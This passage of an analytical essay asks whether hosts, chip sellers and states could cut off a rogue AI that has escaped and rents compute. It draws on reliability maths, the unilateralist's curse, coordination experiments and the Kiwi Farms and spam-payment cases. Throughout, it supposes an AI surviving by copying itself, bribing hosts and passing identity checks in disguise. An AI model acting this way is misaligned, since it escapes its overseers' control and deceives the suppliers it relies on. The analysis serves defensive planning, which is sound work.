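Hosts in one country answer to the same government, and many may buy the same software for checking customers, so their choices can be linked. Knowing each host's probability of defecting is then not enough to calculate the chance that at least one defects. If each of 200 hosts defects with probability 1%, that chance could be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the hosts all defect or all refuse together, and 100% if exactly two defect every time, with each host equally likely to be one of them. The second case could arise if the AI can always pay enough to attract two hosts but never enough for a third.

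The chance of at least one defector is never more than the sum of the hosts' individual probabilities of defecting, whether or not they decide independently. If each of 200 hosts has a 1 in 2,000 chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does is at most 10%.

Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, proves a result about machine parts that helps explain the effect of linked choices. The chances that at least one part works, that at least two work, and so on up to all n, add up to the average number of working parts. That average depends only on each part's own probability of working, so dependence between parts can raise some of these chances only by lowering others. The proof uses only the number of working parts, so it applies equally to the number of suppliers that defect.

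In each of the following markets, every host defects with probability 1%, and the average number of defectors is two.

| How the 200 hosts decide | Chance of meeting a need of 8 | Chance of meeting a need of 50,000 | Chance of meeting a need of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 87% | 1 in 25,000 | Practically zero |
| In 20 independent blocs of ten | 18% | 18% | Practically zero |
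| All together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When hosts tend to accept or refuse together, it is harder for the AI to survive but easier for it to grow. The argument that some host will always say yes depends on hosts making many separate decisions, while the fear that an AI could rent a large part of the market depends on there being few. Anyone who uses both arguments about the same hosts should say how independent those hosts are.

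The same trade-off applies to identity checks. If every host runs its own check and each check has a 1% chance of missing the AI, at least one host will probably let it in, but very few will. If all the hosts rely on one service with the same 1% chance of failure, there is a 99% chance that they all refuse the AI and a 1% chance that they all let it in. A coalition that mainly wants the AI switched off should prefer the shared service, while one that could tolerate a small rogue AI but not a huge one has reason to prefer a variety of checks.

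Looking at suppliers two at a time may not reveal how they are linked. Torrado shows that dependence among larger groups can change a system's reliability even when every pair looks the same as before. Suppose each of three suppliers defects half the time and every pair is independent. All three might never defect together, or they might do so a quarter of the time. If the three were fully independent, they would all defect together an eighth of the time.

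Links between suppliers do the most damage when they span different inputs. A state that makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and generates its own power is a complete path set by itself. Every cut set shares a member with every path set, so this state belongs to every cut set, and the rest of the world cannot stop the AI without it. If the state defects, the AI can keep running even if all three chip sellers refuse.

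Adding one such state to the invented market, with the same 1% chance of defecting as everyone else, raises the AI's overall chance from 2.6% to about 3.5%. Five such states raise it to 7.3%. A single state with a 10% chance of defecting raises it to about 12%, most of it due to that state. A state that merely owns a stock of imported chips is a complete path set only until the chips wear out. Even a self-sufficient state has limited capacity, so it may be able to keep an AI running but not give it everything it wants.

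### Defection by honest mistake

The probability p can reflect honest misjudgment as well as greed or fear. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) derive the same formula in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* for people who all want what is best for everyone. In their model, any member of a group can take an action that affects all of them. Each member estimates whether the action would do good or harm, and the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is far too optimistic. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

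For hosts, the action is serving the AI. Its true value to the world, V, is negative. Each host's estimate is V plus a random error, and the host serves the AI if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a host makes the wrong choice with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N hosts does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, p is about 16%, and with four hosts the chance of at least one mistaken defection is about 50%.

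Besides rogue states and profiteers, the willing defectors could include hosts who keep the AI running out of conscience because they believe it is harmless or the victim of its developer. If the AI promised to behave well, it would need to convince only the most trusting host.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one member can spoil the result by not taking part. In their example, from Norse myth, the god Baldr may return from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A refusal coalition is in the same position, and the mathematics is the same with the sign changed.

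Better evidence has a surprisingly large effect in this model. If the harm is 2.3 times the typical error, each host makes the mistake about 1% of the time, and 200 hosts give the same 87% risk as before. If the harm is 3.3 times the typical error, the risk falls to just under 10%. Hosts could achieve this by reducing their errors by about 30%, for instance by sharing what they know about the AI. In an endnote to the working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, note an exception to the rule that risk approaches certainty as the group grows. If errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit, nobody ever makes the mistake, however large the group. An AI that had openly killed people might come close to meeting this condition, but one that had merely escaped and paid its bills would not.

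A host that remains uncertain can still ask what it would believe if it knew that every other host had judged the AI harmful, since its own choice matters only in that case. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues where the typical error is 1, a member of a group of two should act only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Hosts can also vote. If five hosts each have a 16% chance of error, at least one will defect 58% of the time when they decide separately, but a majority will wrongly vote to serve the AI only about 3% of the time.

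*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, and objects that people often treat it as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent. The objection is fair, and the paper on the curse explains how such agents could escape it. But a host can make that allowance only if it knows it is in this situation, and a host that thinks its customer is a trading firm has no reason to make it.

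Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects more broadly and cites a concession in the paper. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly favour conformity, since much progress began with people who defied the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. For a refusal coalition, the objection has force if the authorities might be wrong about which AI is rogue. A host that keeps a harmless system running against a mistaken order benefits everyone, and by the same arithmetic a mistaken cutoff is as hard to complete as a justified one.

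Hosting a rogue AI differs from the paper's historical examples because it requires continued help. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England. Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough because rabbits multiply without further help. A host can stop serving the AI if it changes its mind. The comparison fits better if the host lets the AI copy itself elsewhere, because the host can't undo that.

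### Surviving, growing and staying small

Refusal is useless for shutting the AI down if one supplier of each input defects. Even then, the AI may not run all the time. For a machine that breaks down and gets repaired, Huseby and Dahl give the long-run share of time it works as

average working time ÷ (average working time + average repair time)

If each host serves the AI for 30 days before finding out, and the AI takes 10 days to find another, it runs 75% of the time. If it tries to keep two hosts, finding and losing each independently, at least one is serving it about 94% of the time. But if hosts find out after 2 days and the search takes 8, an AI with one host at a time runs only 20% of the time. It also uses more than 36 hosts a year, so if none took it back, it would run out of all 200 in about five and a half years. Between hosts, it would need only somewhere to store its weights.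 A coalition could therefore keep the AI switched off most of the time without destroying it.

An AI's growth depends on how much capacity the defectors have, and their number can be a poor guide to that. In the invented market, an AI can grow from 8 accelerators to 5,000, a 625-fold increase, on a single host. At Karnofsky's ten copies per chip, that host could run 50,000 copies, and few people would call that contained. To reach 50,000 accelerators, the AI needs ten hosts, or one government that controls ten, and to reach a million it needs every host. Refusal can therefore be useless for keeping the AI below 5,000 accelerators and still stop it from reaching a million.

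Even if no cut set refuses, refusals may raise the AI's costs enough to keep it small. Suppose an accelerator earns the AI $3 an hour and rents for $2. The AI makes $1 an hour on each one and can use the profit to rent more. If most hosts refuse and the few defectors raise the rent to $4 because of the risk, the AI loses $1 an hour on each. With 8 accelerators and $80,000 in savings, it can carry on for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, but every accelerator it adds makes the money run out sooner.

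The result depends on the gap between what the AI earns and what it pays. If the defectors charge only $2.50, the AI still makes 50 cents on each accelerator, so refusal slows its growth but doesn't stop it. If the AI learns to earn $5, it can profit even at the $4 price, and its growth is limited only by how many accelerators the defectors have.

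## Laboratory experiments with weakest-link groups

Calculating the risk to the whole coalition requires knowing each supplier's chance of defecting, which depends partly on what suppliers expect of one another. Economists have studied such expectations since the 1980s by paying people, usually students, to play games in which everyone's payoff depends on the smallest contribution.

An early experiment gave some support to Hirshleifer's optimism. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When players moved in turn, they free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under best-shot, as theory predicts. When they moved simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. These results fit Varian's argument about visible first movers, though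 hosts would mostly have to choose simultaneously.

### How one low choice drags a group down

The best-known results come from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates each chose an effort from 1 to 7, all at once and without talking. After each round they learned the lowest choice in the group. A player's payoff for the round, in dollars, was

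0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Some of the resulting payoffs are:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7. Players' first choices varied widely, but then moved quickly towards the bottom. Crawford reports that 72% of players had reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds. The groups failed even sooner, because a single player can set the minimum. In all seven groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third.

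Suppose that fourteen players in a group of fifteen choose 7 and one, unsure of the others, chooses 4. The cautious player earns $1.00 and the rest earn $0.70. In the next round, anyone who expects the lowest choice to be 4 again does best by choosing 4. But everyone now knows that somebody is cautious, and one player may try 3 to be safe. That player then earns $0.90, and those at 4 earn $0.80. After a few more such steps, all fifteen are at 1 and earn $0.70 each. Nobody can bring the group back up alone, because a player who returns to 7 while the others stay at 1 earns $0.10.

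This can happen even when the players are neither foolish nor selfish. With these payoffs, a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1 should be at least 50% sure that a single partner will choose 7 before taking the risk of choosing it too. With fourteen partners, the player needs to be about 95% sure of each one.

After effort fell, the experimenters made it free for some groups, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. In the first round, 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% of players chose 1. So the players had understood the game all along, but their success when effort was free did not carry over once it cost them money again. A government that paid hosts for the business they lost by refusing might get very high compliance, but on this evidence it should not expect hosts to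 keep refusing after the payments stopped.

Crawford also describes a companion experiment in which groups of nine earned more when the median effort was higher, and lost money for choosing far from it. These groups settled at their starting median, usually within ten rounds, rather than sliding to lower effort. The payoffs differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that large groups can coordinate if one odd choice barely changes the result. A coalition trying to keep an AI small may be closer to this situation than one trying to switch it off.

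### Pairs, trios and larger groups

Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. Among players who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Among players who changed partners every round, choices showed no clear trend. So part of a pair's advantage seems to come from keeping the same partner, since it can then be worth staying at 7 for a round or two until the other player catches up.

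Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected fifth-round results from several experiments of this kind:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline in coordination has happened by the time a group has three members. A coalition of three chip sellers still looks much safer than one of 200 hosts, as it did in the previous section's invented market. But the calculation there gave each seller a fixed 1% chance of defecting, whereas the groups of three in Weber's table mostly fell short of the best outcome because of what the players expected from one another. Having only three members therefore does not make a coalition safe if refusing is expensive for each of them.

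*Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) uses a rule from game theory to predict a group's effort from its size and what effort costs. The rule divides what a player gains from one more unit of the group's minimum effort by what the player pays for one more unit of their own. It predicts the highest effort if the group has fewer members than this ratio, and the lowest if it has more. Dong and colleagues note that experiments tend to support the rule. Van Huyck and colleagues used a ratio of 2, so a pair is exactly at the threshold and a group of fifteen is far above it.

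For a coalition of 100 suppliers, the cutoff would therefore have to be worth more than 100 times what each supplier loses by refusing. If the cutoff is worth 10,000 and each supplier loses 5 by refusing, the ratio is 2,000, and the rule predicts that all 100 will refuse. This prediction is more hopeful than the earlier result that each supplier would need 93% confidence in every other supplier. Both can be right, because the rule predicts only which outcome a group will settle on. But going from a ratio of 2 to one of 2,000 is a very long extrapolation.

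In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) found that neither more rounds nor higher stakes helped groups reach the best outcome. They tested 78 groups of four in Copenhagen. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and some played for five times as much money as others. Only three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best outcome, and only four of the 40 that played 50. Berninghaus and Ehrhart had reported a much larger difference in 1998, when five of six groups reached the best outcome in games of 90 rounds, compared with one of six in games of 10.

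Gärtner and colleagues used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, partly to make the game harder, so the 1998 result may still hold in easier games. They also raised the benefits and costs of effort together, without changing the ratio. Their result is therefore a reason not to assume that suppliers will cooperate just because a great deal is at stake. If refusing also costs a great deal, the behavior of the Copenhagen players gives no reason to expect suppliers to refuse. If the danger grows while the cost of refusing stays the same, the ratio rises and cooperation may become more likely.

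### Growing a group from two members

Large organisations do manage to coordinate, and Weber thought this might be because most of them started small. Twelve students gathered for the experiment, but only two played at first. The others joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than in the original game.

In nine sessions, newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. When these groups first reached twelve members, their lowest choices were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The lowest choice soon dropped in the group at 4, but it stayed at 3 or more for at least two rounds in the other five groups that were above 1. Weber also ran five groups that had twelve members from the start, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1.

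In three further sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and saw no history. All three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members. In each session, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 the first time they played, so the low result wasn't due to one difficult person per group. A good record helped only if newcomers could see it and existing members knew this.

In Weber's sessions, 24 of the 34 drops in the minimum came just as somebody joined. One group came to expect the minimum to drop by one each time it added a member, and several members began to lower their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber had four participants act as managers and decide how fast to add people. All four went too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with minimums of 6 and 7.

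Weber's experiment seems to support starting a refusal coalition with two or three reliable hosts and adding others gradually while publishing its record, but it is too encouraging unless the founders have something to gain by themselves. Weber's first two players could earn 90 cents a round whatever the ten people outside the game might have done. Two hosts that refuse a rogue AI get no protection while the other 198 will serve it, so they have no success to show newcomers. Exchanging warnings about fraudulent customers might give the founders a reason to start, because two hosts can benefit from it even if nobody else joins. The problem is smaller for an input with very few suppliers, since the founders may already be most of the industry.

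### Talk, leaders and exclusion

Letting players talk often helps them coordinate, though Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of leader in a game where the benefits of coordinating were low compared with the effort required. One suggested an effort level to the group but was free to choose a different one. The other chose first, and the rest saw that choice before making their own. In groups without a leader, effort fell to the lowest level. About 30–40% of groups that had either kind of leader from the start avoided this.

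Leaders did worse with groups that had already failed. Average effort rose for a while after a leader appeared, then fell again. Dong and colleagues had asked followers in advance how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader, so they could work out what would have happened under a bolder one. A sizable minority of followers would have chosen the lowest effort in every case. If a group contains even one such person, everyone else, including the leader, does best by choosing the lowest effort too. Leaders who called for high effort and then didn't choose it themselves were also partly to blame.

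This limits what a government can achieve by leading a voluntary refusal by example. The example can persuade hosts that are willing but nervous. It has no effect on a host that will not respond, and once the others know about that host, they have no reason to respond either. An appeal is also more likely to work before any host has served the AI than after several have.

Excluding the unresponsive member works much better. Riedl, an economist at Maastricht University, and co-authors let players choose whom to play with. Groups reached the fully efficient outcome whatever their size, and total welfare was 40 to 60% higher than in groups without this choice. In the early rounds, players who chose high effort shut out those who chose low effort, and the excluded players learned to choose high effort too.

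Exclusion has the most impressive results of the laboratory remedies, but it transfers badly to hosts trying to cut off an AI. When players shut somebody out, the remaining players are protected at once because that person's effort no longer counts towards their minimum. When hosts expel a defector from their association, the others are no safer, because the AI goes on running on the defector's machines. Expulsion would still be useful as a punishment if it deprived the defector of something it valued, such as network connections or access to new chips. Dong and colleagues mention evidence that fines after each round raise efficiency, and a threat of expulsion would have to work in the same way, by deterring hosts from defecting.

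A newer remedy changes how players share the proceeds. In the usual game, everyone receives the same benefit from the group's minimum. Nikiforakis and co-authors (2025), in *Coordination through bargaining in weakest-link games*, had players bargain over the proceeds instead. This improved coordination, even when people played only once, because they tended to agree on fair divisions that gave more to those who had contributed more. It could have made coordination worse, since a player who works hard can no longer be sure of the return. Hosts could bargain over a compensation fund, if somebody put money into it, but not over shares of safety, because a cutoff protects lax hosts as well as strict ones.

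Because coordination failure has many remedies, some economists conclude that it is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That may well be right for firms and teams. A firm can dismiss a worker who holds everyone up and stop depending on that person's effort, but a refusal coalition has no such power over a host in another country and still needs it to refuse.

### When nobody knows how much is needed

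Players in these games know exactly what each level of effort will achieve, whereas a host tightening its identity checks would not know how strict they must be to catch a disguised AI. The experiment in *All It Takes Is One*, held in Vienna, comes closer to the host's situation. Players in groups of ten had 20 tokens each and could put any number into a common pool. Contributions brought everyone a small return, but every player lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under the sum rule, the group had to contribute ten times that amount in total, so players who gave more could make up for those who gave less.

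Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per player. Others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20, with every whole number equally likely. (Under the sum rule, the ranges applied to the total, at ten times the size.) Before contributing, each player sent the others a non-binding pledge and a proposal for the group. The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

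| Threshold per player | Weakest-link rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When everyone knew the threshold, weakest-link groups did better than groups under the sum rule, as Hirshleifer would have expected. Slight uncertainty about the threshold halved their success rate and great uncertainty reduced it almost to zero, though the average contribution hardly changed. When the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20, only 5% of players contributed nothing. But if such players are scattered at random, 40% of groups of ten will include at least one, which matches the share of groups that were certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than 10.

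Players first went through a round without pledges, in which only 30% of weakest-link groups met the known threshold. With pledges, 90% did. With the widest range of thresholds, pledges raised the average chance of success from 2% to 15%. Most players were honest, and when weakest-link groups knew the threshold, 77% of their members contributed exactly what they had pledged. But in earlier experiments on the sum rule, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players facing an uncertain threshold contributed only about half of what they had promised. In those experiments, the success rate fell from 80% with a known threshold to 7% with an uncertain one.

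The known threshold played roughly the same role for the players in Vienna as the standard of care in Varian's negligence rule would play for hosts. But hosts could still doubt whether a legal standard was high enough, and a host that suspected the AI could pass the required checks anyway would have less reason to pay for them.

### Groups of eighty

A group of fifteen is small compared with an industry. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia so 78 to 90 people could play together, and compared them with groups of ten. They used a bank-run game, not a weakest-link game. In each of 50 rounds, every player had one unit in a bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. Each player received 2 if everyone waited and 1 if everyone withdrew. The payoff from waiting fell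 as more people withdrew, and beyond a certain share of withdrawals it was lower than the payoff from withdrawing.

Waiting instead of withdrawing resembles refusing to serve the AI, in that it makes sense only if enough others do the same, but here the group can spare some members. Waiting remained the better choice as long as fewer than 30% withdrew in one version and fewer than 50% in the other.

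| Tipping point | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 of 12 ended in a run | 8 of 8 ended in a run |
| 50% | 6 of 6 ended with everyone or nearly everyone waiting | 4 of 4 ended the same way |

According to standard theory, ten players is already a large group, so adding seventy more should have changed nothing. In the first paid round, people in small and large groups withdrew at similar rates, and the difference appeared only as they reacted to one another. Questionnaire answers suggested that players in large groups were less sure what the others would do. *Coordination Failure in Experimental Banks of Different Sizes* found a size effect even when banks had only five, seven or ten depositors and their membership kept changing. Withdrawals were on average 12% higher in the large banks than in the small ones.

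These results support part of the argument that keeping an AI small is easier than switching it off, since a coalition that can succeed without half its members looks stable at any size. But the margin has to be large. In the invented market of 200 hosts, an AI that needs 50,000 accelerators must find ten defectors, so the coalition can lose only nine members, or 4.5%. The large groups in the experiments failed every time, even though they could lose nearly 30% of theirs. A margin of 4.5% is therefore not reassuring by itself, although the payoffs are too different for an exact comparison, and a host's reward for refusing might be far higher than a depositor's for waiting.

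Before each round, Arifovic and colleagues also showed everyone a forecast that many or few people would withdraw. The players knew the forecasts were random. Two of the twelve small groups with the 30% tipping point learned to follow them, waiting or withdrawing together as the forecast changed. One large group did so for a while, until too few of its members switched back to waiting, and it ended in a run like the others. An official appeal to refuse would carry more information than a random forecast, but the result suggests that a public signal needs backing, such as a penalty, to keep a large group acting together.

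### Bribes, deception and the law

In all the weakest-link games described here, every player gains if everyone cooperates fully. Some suppliers of a rogue AI might see no gain in a joint refusal, because they doubt the danger or expect to escape it. The experiments therefore overstate a refusal coalition's chances, and even in them, groups of students with identical payoffs often failed to cooperate fully.

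Nobody pays the students to choose a low number, either. In the game that van Huyck and colleagues used, a player in a group where everyone chooses 7 loses 60 cents by dropping to 1, so an outsider could buy that player's defection for 61 cents. In a group of fifteen, the other fourteen would lose $1.20 each, or $16.80 altogether, in that round alone. The outsider might never have to pay again, because the rest of the group would probably choose lower numbers in later rounds. In this respect too, the experiments are too optimistic about whether suppliers would keep refusing a rogue AI, and by a wide margin if the AI has money.

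The lack of an adversary in these experiments matters somewhat less than it first appears, because the weakest-link rule already lets the most reluctant member decide the outcome. An adversary that only found this member would change nothing. But it could make the member more reluctant by concentrating all its offers and threats on that one supplier, then moving on to the next if they failed. The groups that Weber grew to twelve members had to withstand their own doubts but faced no outside pressure of this kind.

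Experimenters also take care that everyone understands the situation. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), a study of 606 students at Purdue University, the experimenters assured participants that they all had the same instructions and that "we will not deceive you in any way". Players in such an experiment choose low effort on purpose, whereas a host may supply a rogue AI without knowing it, and pledges and leadership can't correct a mistake the host hasn't noticed. Laboratory success rates are therefore best read as the chance that hosts will try to refuse, which doesn't account for those that try and fail.

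In two other ways, the experiments are too pessimistic about a coalition backed by law. Most of these players could not talk freely, sign a contract or find out who had let the group down, and no court could order them to choose 7. Hosts are identifiable companies, and many answer to governments that can fine them. The benefit of a higher minimum was also only about twice the cost of effort, and that ratio may be far too low for an AI that threatens many lives.

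The rounds in which effort was free give some idea of how much the law could achieve. A fine large enough to cancel the profit from serving the AI would put hosts in about the same position as those players, 96% of whom ended up choosing 7. At that rate, about eight of 200 hosts would still serve the AI.

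## Case studies: refused hosting, refused payments and smallpox

Companies and governments have faced similar cooperation problems with far more at stake than the few dollars students lose in a laboratory, and three of their attempts ended very differently. In 2022, internet companies cut off a harassment forum, but it soon came back. About ten years earlier, banks stopped taking card payments for goods advertised by spam, which hurt the sellers. By 1980, every country had eliminated smallpox.

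### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a web forum, launched in 2013, whose members pick out people online to mock and harass. They publish their targets' addresses and contact their families and employers, and some targets have killed themselves. Hundreds of server-rental companies refused to serve the forum between 2014 and 2019, as did Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016 (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023, *No Easy Way Out*). None of these refusals reduced the forum's activity.

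In August 2022 a member of the forum made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. The activist responded with a Twitter campaign to make companies drop the forum. The campaign mainly targeted Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks (floods of traffic that knock a site offline). Other companies soon had to decide whether to drop the forum too.

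| Date in 2022 | Who refused | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | Internet providers, which discarded traffic addressed to it | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Activity fell by about 20%, but the forum stayed up at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare | The Russian address went down |
| 6 September | hCaptcha, which screens out bots | The forum moved to other addresses, with protection from a firm called DiamWall |
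| 15 September | DiamWall and the provider of one of its web addresses | Offline from 19 to 26 September |
| From 23 October | The network operators Zayo, Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Voxility | Offline from 23 to 29 October |

At least ten suppliers refused within a few months, in what was probably the industry's most extensive effort of this kind. But the forum needed only one supplier of each kind at a time. For hosting, its owner turned to VanwaTech, which described itself as neutral and uncensored, and later to 1776 Solutions, which he had founded. He also used open-source software to build his own filter against attack traffic. Four of the five network operators that refused belong to a top tier of only about 15 companies in the world, but the owner got around all five by sending traffic through other networks.

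From Cloudflare's refusal to the end of the year, the forum was completely offline for 15 days out of 120. Once activity had settled, its posts, active users and traffic were about half what they had been. Around 87% of the casual members left, but about half of the core members stayed. The core made up 9% of all members and had written 80% of the posts. Vu and colleagues think the campaign might count as a success if it aimed only to hurt the forum, but clearly failed if it aimed to get rid of it.

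Cloudflare and DiamWall both refused to serve the forum, even though Cloudflare had said that dropping it would only slow it down for a while and DiamWall noted that it could find another provider. In the earlier model, a supplier that expects its refusal to be wasted keeps serving, but that assumes the supplier loses something by refusing. Cloudflare spoke of an immediate threat to human life, and although it denied giving in to the campaign, keeping such a customer was clearly becoming unpleasant. A supplier that would rather be rid of a customer doesn't need confidence that other suppliers will refuse too.

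The public pressure soon faded. Campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August but fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later. The activist who had started the campaign declared the forum dead and moved on, while its owner kept repairing it.

An episode from May 2023 suggests that suppliers can be more reluctant to refuse a customer who has few alternatives. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for sites on the dark web, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates and gave the forum three days to find a replacement. A day later it postponed the decision, after someone pointed out in a polite message that only one other organisation issues such certificates. Harica seems to have hesitated because its refusal might have decided the outcome, although in theory that is when a supplier has the most reason to refuse.

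### The campaigners' reply

Liz Fong-Jones, who spoke for the group End Kiwi Farms in November 2023, argued in the talk *Reverse engineering hate* (2023) that the four months Vu and colleagues had measured were far too few to judge a process that takes months or years. By the time of the talk, 16 months into the work, 42 providers had dropped the forum, or about one every 12 days. Fong-Jones also objected that researchers could not observe much of the effort because it was private, and that some of the forum's apparent newcomers might be old members who had lost their passwords. Vu and colleagues had checked for such members and found that only about 5% of the new usernames closely resembled rare old ones, but their check would miss anyone who had chosen a completely different name.

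An ordinary website uses three to five providers at most. The owner of Kiwi Farms bought each component separately, often through shell companies, and some sellers did not know whom they were supplying. A diagram of the forum's connections in November 2022 shows at least five outside companies. The campaign therefore removed roughly eight times as many suppliers as the forum needed at any one time.

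To remove a supplier, the volunteers first complained to the company hosting the forum and waited a week. If it did nothing, they went to the company that provided the host's connection, with evidence that the host had refused to act, and so on up the chain. Each step took several weeks, and the waits grew longer because bigger companies were busier or cared less. If complaints failed, they looked for sympathetic employees, and after that they sued. Twelve volunteers spent thousands of hours on this and about £100,000 on litigation, and worked with legal teams in four countries. A government could spend much more, but that would not necessarily have made the companies answer faster, and the owner could often replace a supplier in days.

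Later events partly supported each side. Vu and colleagues report that the forum at some point regained its earlier level of activity, so even the halving was temporary. Then, from May to July 2023, it operated mainly on the dark web, and its return to the ordinary web that July was unstable. At that point, the campaigners may have seemed to be winning.

The forum is still running in 2026. Its operating company and the imageboard 4chan sued Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator, in August 2025 over Ofcom's demands under the Online Safety Act. A US judge dismissed the suit in September 2026. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes the judge repeating the plaintiffs' statement that neither has any operations or infrastructure outside the United States. If that is accurate, the owner no longer needs any foreign host. Fong-Jones was right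 that four months was too early to judge the campaign, but the forum's survival after four years counts against it.

The lawsuit also shows how a holdout's location can protect it. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) explains that Ofcom would probably need American courts to collect any fine, and that those courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties. Preston Byrne, a lawyer for the two sites and a fierce critic of Ofcom, writes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four defied it. Taken at face value, that is 98% compliance, about the same as among the students who could choose high effort for free, but it does not help Ofcom against the other four.

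### Banks and spam

Around 2010, much of the world's spam advertised counterfeit medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced this business from the email to the sale to find where it would be easiest to interrupt. They collected three months of spam from several sources, recorded where the advertised sites registered their domain names and hosted their servers, and made more than 100 purchases to see who took the money. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the advertised products, and one bank in Azerbaijan processed more than 60% of the test purchases.

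Like Kiwi Farms, the sellers needed only one willing supplier, in their case a bank. But a bank is much harder to replace than a host. Anyone can rent a server in minutes from a great many companies, usually without explaining what it is for. To take cards, a shop needs an account with a bank that belongs to a card network such as Visa. If customers dispute their payments and the shop can't refund them, the bank may have to cover the loss, so it wants to know what the shop sells. An application can take days or weeks, and many banks turn away trades that attract a lot of disputes. A seller of counterfeit pills therefore had few banks to choose from, out of the thousands that could have processed its payments.

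The time a seller takes to find a new supplier matters because it earns nothing while it looks. Suppose investigators take 20 days to find each new supplier and make it refuse. A seller that can replace a supplier in one day is out of action about 5% of the time, while one that needs 20 days is out half the time.

Investigators could also find these banks fairly easily. A shop has to accept orders from strangers, so an investigator can place an order and learn which bank received the money with help from the bank that issued the card. The seller can start asking new customers for proof of identity, but that drives away real customers too.

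The card networks also have power over the banks. A bank that breaks a network's rules risks a fine or, at worst, the loss of all its card business, which is worth far more than the business of a few spam shops. A bank expelled from a card network can no longer take cards for anyone, whereas a host expelled from its association can still serve an AI. No organisation had this kind of power over the companies that hosted Kiwi Farms.

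To study what happened when companies used this power, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the banking relationships of sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years. They combined their own purchases with real efforts by brand owners and card networks to shut sellers out. The refusals hurt the sellers, who could not take cards again until another bank accepted them. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, reports that refusing payments also worked against DDoS-for-hire services, by limiting what they could do and making it riskier for them to accept money. When the FBI instead took down such services, attacks fell sharply, but Vu and colleagues report that the market recovered quickly.

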